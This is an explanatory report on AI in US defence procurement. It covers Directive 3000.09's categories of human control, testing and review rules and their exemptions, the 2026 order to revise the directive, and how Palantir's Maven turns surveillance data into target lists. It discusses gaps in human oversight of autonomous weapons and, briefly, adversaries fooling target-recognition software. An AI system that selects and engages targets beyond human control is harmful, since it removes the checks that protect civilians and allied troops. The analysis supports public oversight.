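# Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled surveillance in US defence procurement: what is deployed and where oversight falls short

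## The systems being bought and the meaning of human control

The United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, buys artificial intelligence for most stages of fighting, including software that sorts satellite images and intercepted signals, drones that steer themselves into a target, and weapons that shoot down drones. Navy ships have carried guns that can fire without a human command since the 1980s. The newer developments are the spread of machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules, and the use of such programs to find targets in a large war. During the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used AI to help strike 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That figure comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI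 officer, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

The Pentagon has serious reasons to want this speed. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command left much of the information it collected unused because it had too few analysts. Drones, many of them cheap, account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Other things being equal, an army that needs an hour to decide will lose to one that needs a minute, but the slower army spends some of that hour on checks.

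### Four groups of purchases

Decision-support software finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The best-known example is the contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System. In a March 2026 video, Stanley showed how Maven can identify potential targets and move them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Staff previously did this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved each detection by hand.

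AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a one-way attack drone, which carries an explosive and destroys itself by flying into its target. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected even after the data link failed, but a human pilot flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

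Counter-drone and air-defence systems work against objects that may arrive within seconds. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on Navy ships, can search for an incoming missile, track it and fire on it in automatic mode. The Pentagon now wants many more defences against small, cheap drones. In November 2026, Hegseth issued a memo to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding these defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

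Surveillance tools collect or analyse data about people and places, often with no strike planned. They are better classified by use than by product. For example, Claude, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, can sift intelligence for a targeting staff, and another user could use it to analyse records about people in the United States. AI-assisted surveillance was among the uses that worried Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*.

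These differences affect which rules apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Maven and Claude therefore fall outside it, even where their output determines which targets a commander sees. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

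### One target through the kill chain

Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps of detecting a target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. Suppose the target is a truck-mounted missile launcher under some trees.

The first step is detection, in which a drone or satellite photographs the area and image-recognition software marks a shape that resembles a launcher. People influence this step by choosing where to point the sensor and how high a confidence score a shape needs before the software marks it. They may never look at the images in which the software marked nothing.

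Software can identify the object by comparing it with intercepted signals, older photographs and databases, then assign it a label and a priority. An analyst can open the image, check the age of the records behind the label and judge whether the vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. An outdated record can produce a wrong label at this step, and everyone involved in later steps relies on that label.

A commander decides whether to approve a strike. By then, software may have proposed a weapon and a time and estimated the harm to civilians. The commander can accept the plan, change it, send it back or reject it, with advice from judge advocates, the lawyers who serve inside military commands. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. Lyngaas found in interviews with legal experts that the law does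 not explicitly limit where in the kill chain commanders may use AI.

During the strike, a guided missile may fly to fixed coordinates, while a drone with a camera and recognition software may follow the launcher if it drives off. A person can call off the attack only while the link to the weapon works and the weapon can still respond. Software can then compare images taken before and after the strike, and an analyst can look for what the comparison misses, such as dead civilians in the next building. That assessment also informs the decision whether to strike again.

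David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction lies "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain." That distinction is clear enough at the moment of firing but much less clear earlier, when software is narrowing down possible targets. If software has reduced ten thousand images to forty candidates, a commander may personally decide on all forty without having had any part in selecting them.

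### Who selects the target

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The table lists the directive's three categories beside the "loop" phrases that officials and scholars use more often, though the two sets of terms match only roughly.

| Category | Who selects the target | What a person does after activation | Common phrase | Example |
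|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | Possibly nothing, as with a "fire and forget" missile | Human in the loop | Switchblade 600 |
| Operator-supervised weapon | The weapon | Watches, and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable | Human on the loop | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon | Nothing further is necessary | Human out of the loop | Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radar transmitters |

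A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until a person acts, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, only the second can still fire.

A single weapon can fit more than one category of human control. Anduril, a defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under the supervision of an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security pointed out that the military would therefore be using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox, who wrote that another system could work with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". A buyer who knows only the category on the contract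 does not know what the weapon could do under different settings or orders.

A second problem is that the phrase "specific group of targets" becomes unclear once the targets disperse. The directive's examples are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade launching a swarm of drones at one such formation, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether it is still engaging the group the commander selected or selecting targets itself, so the same drones arguably now fall into a different category under the directive.

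US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, despite many news reports that it does. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal ones. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed an offensive autonomous weapon and no Pentagon statement that rules out its having done so.

The Pentagon's general position sounds firmer than this. An official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the department's policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions."

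The written standard is looser. A weapon's design must allow its users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The looser standard can be defended because a ship's crew with a missile twenty seconds away cannot deliberate like a planning staff with a day to spare. The US government argued on such grounds in a 2018 paper that no single level of judgment fits every weapon and every kind of war. American diplomats made the same argument in Geneva in March 2026, when they again declined to accept fixed thresholds, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

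But a flexible standard is hard to reconcile with the word "always". Craig Martell, who held Stanley's post in 2024, told a government symposium then that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, according to The Washington Times (2024). His remark is compatible with the 2026 statement if "critical operational decisions" covers the decision to send out a weapon but not each shot it fires. The statement, as NOTUS quoted it, does not define "critical".

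### When approval amounts to control

Even a person who is clearly in the loop may control very little. Witnesses made this point at a hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held on 16 September 2026. They argued that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions that AI has shaped, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Commission's official hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and advocacy groups, and none from the Pentagon. Their argument was that approval proves only that somebody pressed a button, and it does not depend on how carefully US operators actually worked.

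For approval to count as control, the person needs time, information and the power to refuse.

Human reviewers need enough time to examine each target, not merely to confirm that a recommendation has appeared. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is roughly one every three minutes. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a single target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may prepare targets long before a war. But at that rate, giving each target an hour of one person's attention would require about twenty reviewers working at all times. Time pressure matters because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that a commander could approve a partly invented intelligence assessment in seconds, though she presents this as a risk rather than a documented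 case.

Information means knowing which sensor a recommendation is based on, how old the record is, and how often the software errs in similar scenes. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer on the Joint Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. They can answer that only if someone kept a record. According to Hehir, when the department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI.

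People can make targeting errors even when they have several sources of information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters, so he authorised fire. His men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports. He would still leave the decision to a person, at least in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or aiming a rifle. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is far less to confuse them.

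The power to refuse depends partly on engineering. An operator who has lost the radio link to a drone cannot call it back. It also depends on organisation. A junior officer who can formally reject a recommendation, but must justify every rejection and no approvals, will probably approve. Both the technical means to refuse and the practical freedom to do so must exist before the weapon reaches its target.

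Defenders of the Pentagon's standard reply that people can exercise control earlier. A commander who restricts a weapon to one type of vessel, in a stretch of empty sea, for ten minutes has made the important judgment without approving any shot. That seems right, but the three conditions still apply at that earlier stage. The commander needs time to set the limits, knowledge of how the weapon behaves within them, and the ability to decide against deploying it.

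### How the Pentagon buys, and what an update changes

A program of record is a procurement effort with its own funded line in the defence budget. In this slower route, a military service writes requirements, a company builds to them, testers examine the result, and Congress can see the funding every year. A rapid prototype agreement lets the Pentagon pay a company to build and demonstrate a working version outside most ordinary contracting rules, and a successful prototype can go into production without a new competition. Hegseth wants to buy more drones this way. In September 2026 he told the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems to try out a new buying process with rapid testing and fielding, although most of the money stays with the military departments, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

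The Pentagon pays under a commercial software licence for access to a product that the supplier also sells to others and usually keeps changing after the sale. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 directs Pentagon organisations to consider existing software, open-source code and commercial products, including software rented as a service, before developing anything new. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* gives the aim as efficiency and faster delivery.

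Reviewers who approve an artillery shell can expect the thousandth shell to behave like the first. They have no such assurance with software, especially when it uses machine learning. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, describes AI systems as "trained, not programmed". Nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave in conditions unlike their training. If a company retrains a recognition model to spot a new type of launcher, the new version may find more launchers but also mistake more lorries for them. An engineer cannot establish this by reading the changed numbers inside the model, so someone has to run the tests again on scenes like those in which troops will use it.

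Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for renewed testing after a change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive does not cover decision-support software, which is also the kind of product most likely to be supplied under a licence with frequent updates. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that lawmakers can write a rule for AI and find it outdated six months later.

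Repeated testing takes time, and Hegseth has openly favoured speed. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Delay is a risk to troops who need a working defence against drones, but so is an untested update to the software that identifies their targets.

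### The checks

Seven kinds of check could catch a failure, some before a system enters use and some only after harm.

- Internal policy: Directive 3000.09 sets the standard of human judgment and requires top officials to approve some autonomous weapons.
- Testing: evaluators try hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- Legal review: military lawyers advise on the lawfulness of weapons before purchase and of targets before a strike.
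- Inspectors: the Pentagon's inspector general and Congress's auditors examine practice, and the auditors found in October 2026 that AI projects do not always closely follow Pentagon guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.
- Congress: lawmakers control the money and can demand information, including a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
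- Courts: judges can hear challenges to the Pentagon's conduct, such as Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk.
- Supplier terms: a contract can restrict uses, though Google's reported agreement gives the company no veto over lawful operations, according to an account of press reports from Fudan University.

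## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its revision

Directive 3000.09 is the only check listed here that the Pentagon wrote specifically for weapons that can choose their own targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. Because the directive is an internal instruction rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

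People disagreed about what the 2023 version was for. An unnamed official described it in a Department of Defense news article as "a clarification, not a major change." Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that it did not radically alter the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) suggested that it was designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to "human operators", while the new one refers to "commanders or operators". Dropping the word "human" makes no difference, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

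### What the Pentagon must test

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire.

Every covered weapon must go through testing, including those that need no approval from senior officials. Engineers check that the hardware and software meet their specification and suit the job, which the directive calls verification and validation. Testers then try the weapon under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. They must establish that it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else breaks off or prompts the operator for more input. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior its designers did not plan. If the weapon contains AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram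 it on new data to fix faults found in the field. The directive does set tests for AI inside a weapon, so NOTUS's report that it has no specific testing protocols for AI is true only of AI that advises a commander.

These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through a rapid prototype agreement, and continue after the first operational tests. After a software change, renewed tests must show that critical safety features still work. If the change affects how the weapon switches between states, such as from searching to attacking, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may order new trials of the whole system.

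The directive does not specify a permitted error rate. It requires designers to minimise failures, which the glossary explains as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging, which is reasonable because a weapon that never fires is useless. The directive leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the directive whether a drone would pass if one in every hundred vehicles it attacked was the wrong one.

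### Who signs the senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three top officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign both times. The third signatory is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2022) described the older text as requiring the signature of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so the 2023 version moved the military signature down one rank.

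At the development stage, the three officials must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also see a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the fielding stage, tests must have shown that trained operators can use the weapon properly and that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The owning organisation must also have a way to detect changes in the battlefield or the incoming data. A working group of officials from the policy, testing, legal and AI offices supports the signatories. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the group was new in the reissued directive.

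Formal development of a major programme starts at "Milestone B", a decision point in Pentagon procurement. For other programmes it starts after the preliminary design review and the work to reduce technical risk. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, even as a prototype, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A unit may therefore fly an autonomous drone in an exercise before the final approval, but may not take it to war. The directive requires both reviews if the Pentagon is to develop a weapon and then field it, which suggests that a drone a company has already developed at its own expense might face only the review before fielding.

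An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved, but the directive does not define "substantially". Retraining a drone to recognise another type of vehicle arguably changes its target set. It is less clear whether retraining it only to work better in rain would require a review, although its errors may change just as much.

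### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
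- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, which can have people inside. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. The defensive exemptions matter most for air-defence and counter-drone systems, whose crews may have only seconds to react.

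An exempt weapon must still meet the standard of human judgment and pass its tests and legal review. Oversight of the decision to exempt it is weaker. The directive calls for officials to document that decision before development and again before fielding, but it doesn't require anyone outside the buying organisation to check it. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review when a military department or agency asks. A service under pressure to deliver thousands of drones has an obvious reason to interpret the exemptions broadly and avoid asking for that advice.

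The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver, and the directive sets no test for urgency and no expiry date for waivers. The waiver covers only the review requirements. Other parts of the directive require weapons testing and legal review, so on a plain reading those duties still apply. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

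### The legal review of a new weapon

The legal review of a weapon covers whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. A lawyer who advises on a strike later assesses whether that attack on that target is lawful. A weapon that passes review can still be used in an unlawful attack.

The requirement for legal review comes from the Pentagon's general rules for procurement and the law of war, not from Directive 3000.09. The directive applies those rules to the purchase or modification of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so many weapons that never go to the three senior officials for approval still need legal review. Reviewers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates the review for weapons that also need senior approval.

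Lawyers who review weapons with learning software rely heavily on the testers. Whether a drone's users can direct it at a military target depends partly on how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and lawyers cannot work that out from the design. To speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon has told its lawyers to finish them generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and its components to share completed reviews, according to a Pentagon release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be plenty for a net launcher that lawyers have seen before, but whether it is enough for software that chooses its own targets depends largely on what counts as "necessary information".

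### One drone under three settings

Suppose the Army buys a drone to attack enemy ground forces. The drone has a camera, a small warhead and software that recognises armoured vehicles, and it has three settings.

| Setting | What the operator does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen target | Marks one tank on a screen | Semi-autonomous | Not required if the Army intends no autonomous setting for use |
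| Type and area | Names a model of tank and draws a box on a map | Autonomous | Required |
| Supervised search | Watches the drone choose and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required |

With the type-and-area setting, the drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects which tanks in the area to destroy. This setting is the most likely to mislead, because a person has chosen what to attack and where, and many people would say that a human was in the loop. Under the directive's glossary, however, neither a general class of targets nor even "a particular model of tank" counts as a "specific target group" of the kind an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. Noah Tan wrote in Just Security that the directive's narrow examples "could suggest" that a class such as any armoured vehicle is too broad, but the text is clearer on this point than he allows.

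A drone that searches for targets inside a box drawn on a map is not always an autonomous weapon under the directive. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch, and the directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only targets the operator selected. The drone may qualify on the same reasoning if a scout has found one tank in a clearing and the operator draws the box tightly around it. If the operator draws the box around a valley because tanks often pass through it, the operator has not selected any specific targets, so this reasoning does not apply.

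If the Army intends to use all three settings, the whole drone needs senior review, even for a unit that only ever marks its targets by hand, because the directive expressly includes weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. If the Army says it intends to use only the chosen-target setting, it could probably field the drone without the three signatures. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only what an operator selected. A drone with dormant autonomous settings fits both definitions, but the exemption depends on intended use. Regional commanders may not switch on the other settings later without approval, but the exempt drone would differ from the one that needed review only by that order and perhaps a software lock.

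Whether a drone is exempt also depends on its mission. If the Army assigns the same drone, under supervised search, to protect a staffed base by ramming incoming drones, it falls within the defensive exemption, even though its code is unchanged.

### What is known of the reviews

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that in March 2019, more than six years after Carter issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. This might mean that nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon for attack, that the services had designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, or that they had classified some weapons too generously. An outsider cannot tell which from the statement alone.

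In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the department had since started the review process and was applying the revised directive's rigorous requirements, but that the details were classified. The following month a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and officials did not explicitly say why. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, had given the same answer that summer.

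Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knew which American drones could search for targets without a radio link would know not to waste effort jamming them. A yearly count of weapons reviewed, approved and refused would reveal far less, but the public does not have one. Just Security, for example, names Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as a project that could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon, and the public cannot find out whether anyone has reviewed it.

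### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security. Its premise is that earlier administrations slowed the military down with undue bureaucracy while competitors kept building autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also presents AI as a way to protect American troops and make attacks precise enough to spare civilians.

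The memorandum's policy has four headings. "Adoption" means identifying missions where AI would help and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". "Adaptation" means using commercial or open-source systems where possible. "Assurance" requires that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier be able to switch off or materially alter a system without the government's approval. "Accountability" keeps commanders and agency heads responsible and forbids unlawful surveillance.

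Trump's order to revise Directive 3000.09 is one sentence long. The secretary was to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and must review the directive every year after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and be consistent with the four headings. Trump did not order the Pentagon to keep or abolish the senior review. Officials can cite the heading on adoption to argue that the three signatures are an unnecessary barrier, or the heading on assurance to argue for keeping them. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment", which the whole directive is based on.

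The timetable is also a little odd, because the Pentagon had to finish revising the directive, including its rules on testing weapons, a month before new standard methods for testing AI in national security were due. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit those methods. A classified annex to the memorandum was due on the same day as the revised directive, so part of the policy may never become public.

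Lawyers and former officials read the order very differently. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to the memorandum as a whole and argued that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

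Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum more calmly in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz found more continuity than change in it and said that people already expected an update to the directive, but he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy. Horowitz seems right about continuity on the wording alone, because the sentence about Directive 3000.09 would permit a radical revision but does not call for one.

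No revised directive was public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. It would have to notify the defence committees of a change, but that would not make the text public. The 2023 version therefore remains the latest one available to the public, and officials do not always describe it accurately. One official, citing the directive, told NOTUS that autonomous functions have always had a human operator "in the loop". The 2023 text does not say this, and it sets out an approval process for weapons that need no further intervention from an operator.

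### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) asked for answers by 26 June to six questions:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or through the targeting recommendations of decision-support software?
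- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary will manipulate a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
- What safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Has the Pentagon briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or crossing it, and how often does it do so?
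- Who is responsible for limiting civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for such weapons, have its own staff for it?

Gallego's questions about allies add to the usual debate the argument that careful testing protects military power as well as civilians. If an enemy learned to make an American drone mistake a farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, it could provoke a deadly accident in a country that hosts an American base, and that country's government might then restrict or close the base. This would help the enemy more than shooting the drone down. A Pentagon in a hurry ought to find this argument harder to dismiss. Gallego asks what would happen if the revision weakened the tests, but his letter does not show that it will.

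Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back from Hegseth's office, though the deadline had not yet passed. DefenseScoop's report on the letter, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, noted that the Pentagon was still disclosing little about how it applied the directive.

### What should count as an autonomous weapon

The most ambitious proposal for the revision is in *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that the Pentagon should treat the software that directs drones as a weapon in its own right. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, selecting and engaging targets, but officials look for autonomy in the drone or missile. Bondar and Mande expect that the software, which combines sensor data, assigns targets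 and decides when to strike, will soon select and engage targets without an operator.

Their main evidence is Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through battlefield software called Delta. They estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in that war. If software of this kind sent a hundred drones to a hundred sets of coordinates it had picked itself, an inspector who examined one drone would find nothing autonomous about its choice of target, because it only flies where it is told. But if the inspector treated the software and the drones as one system, that system would plainly be an autonomous weapon. The directive does not settle which view is correct, because it takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms.

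That is a real gap, but the scope of the proposed remedy is unclear. The new definition would cover any "agent" capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. Software that only recommends targets for a person to approve, as Maven does, would seem to remain outside it. Yet CSIS also says that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that schedules fuel for bombers, which three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would then have to review. Bondar and Mande want the United States to begin experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its use in combat, and they do not intend the wider definition to slow that work.

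Tan, writing in Just Security, asks for less. He would keep the directive's structure but have the Pentagon specify how tightly an operator must define a group of targets and which rules apply when the group scatters. He also wants it to address what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps. He accepts that autonomy may come to depend more on a network of connected systems than on any single weapon, which brings him closer to the CSIS position than his call for an "update" rather than an "overhaul" suggests.

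Better definitions would not settle every case. Tan cites the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that Libyan government forces used in the country's second civil war. Its manufacturer states that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. The two sides disagree about what the operator did before the link was gone, which a definition cannot establish.

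Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is the least worried about the text. He told NOTUS that his team drafted it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He knows the process from the inside, but he is also defending his own work. His argument that the military has an incentive to deploy reliable weapons is strong when a malfunction would hurt the troops using them. It is weaker when a drone works smoothly but destroys the wrong truck ten miles away, because the unit that launched it may never find out. Horowitz would also like Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law, so that a yearly revision could not change it.

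## Maven Smart System: from surveillance data to target lists

A reliable weapon will still destroy the wrong truck if someone has mislabelled it as a rocket launcher. The US military now does much of its target labelling in Palantir's Maven Smart System. By March 2026, every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in a region of the world) was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

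### From drone footage to a targeting platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that when the project began, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies in drone feeds (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Satellite images added to the backlog. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by an executive of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

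Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. By then the project had working image recognition, but engineers soon found that this was not enough, because analysts still had to move each detection between disconnected systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer in 2026 that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

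The Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned the recognition software into a targeting platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how developers sat with soldiers, changed the software in 90-day cycles and tried each version in the next exercise. At least 21 companies took part. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and that many people consider the most efficient in US military history.

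That comparison is the best public evidence for what Maven can do, and Pentagon supporters often cite it. It measures efficiency, the standard the corps's commander also used to judge the project. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so they could not show how often 20 people in a real war would approve a strike on the wrong building.

### How a target moves through the system

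Maven first collects data from sources including satellites, drones, ground radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS. Stanley testified that during the Iran war his teams added new sources of intercepted signals and met the command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

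Image-recognition models then search the pictures. When a model finds something that resembles a vehicle or a weapons store, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Users can choose which models to run, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

The platform shows these detections on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians. This makes contradictions easier to notice, but it can also make weak evidence look strong, since three entries at the same spot may all come from one old report.

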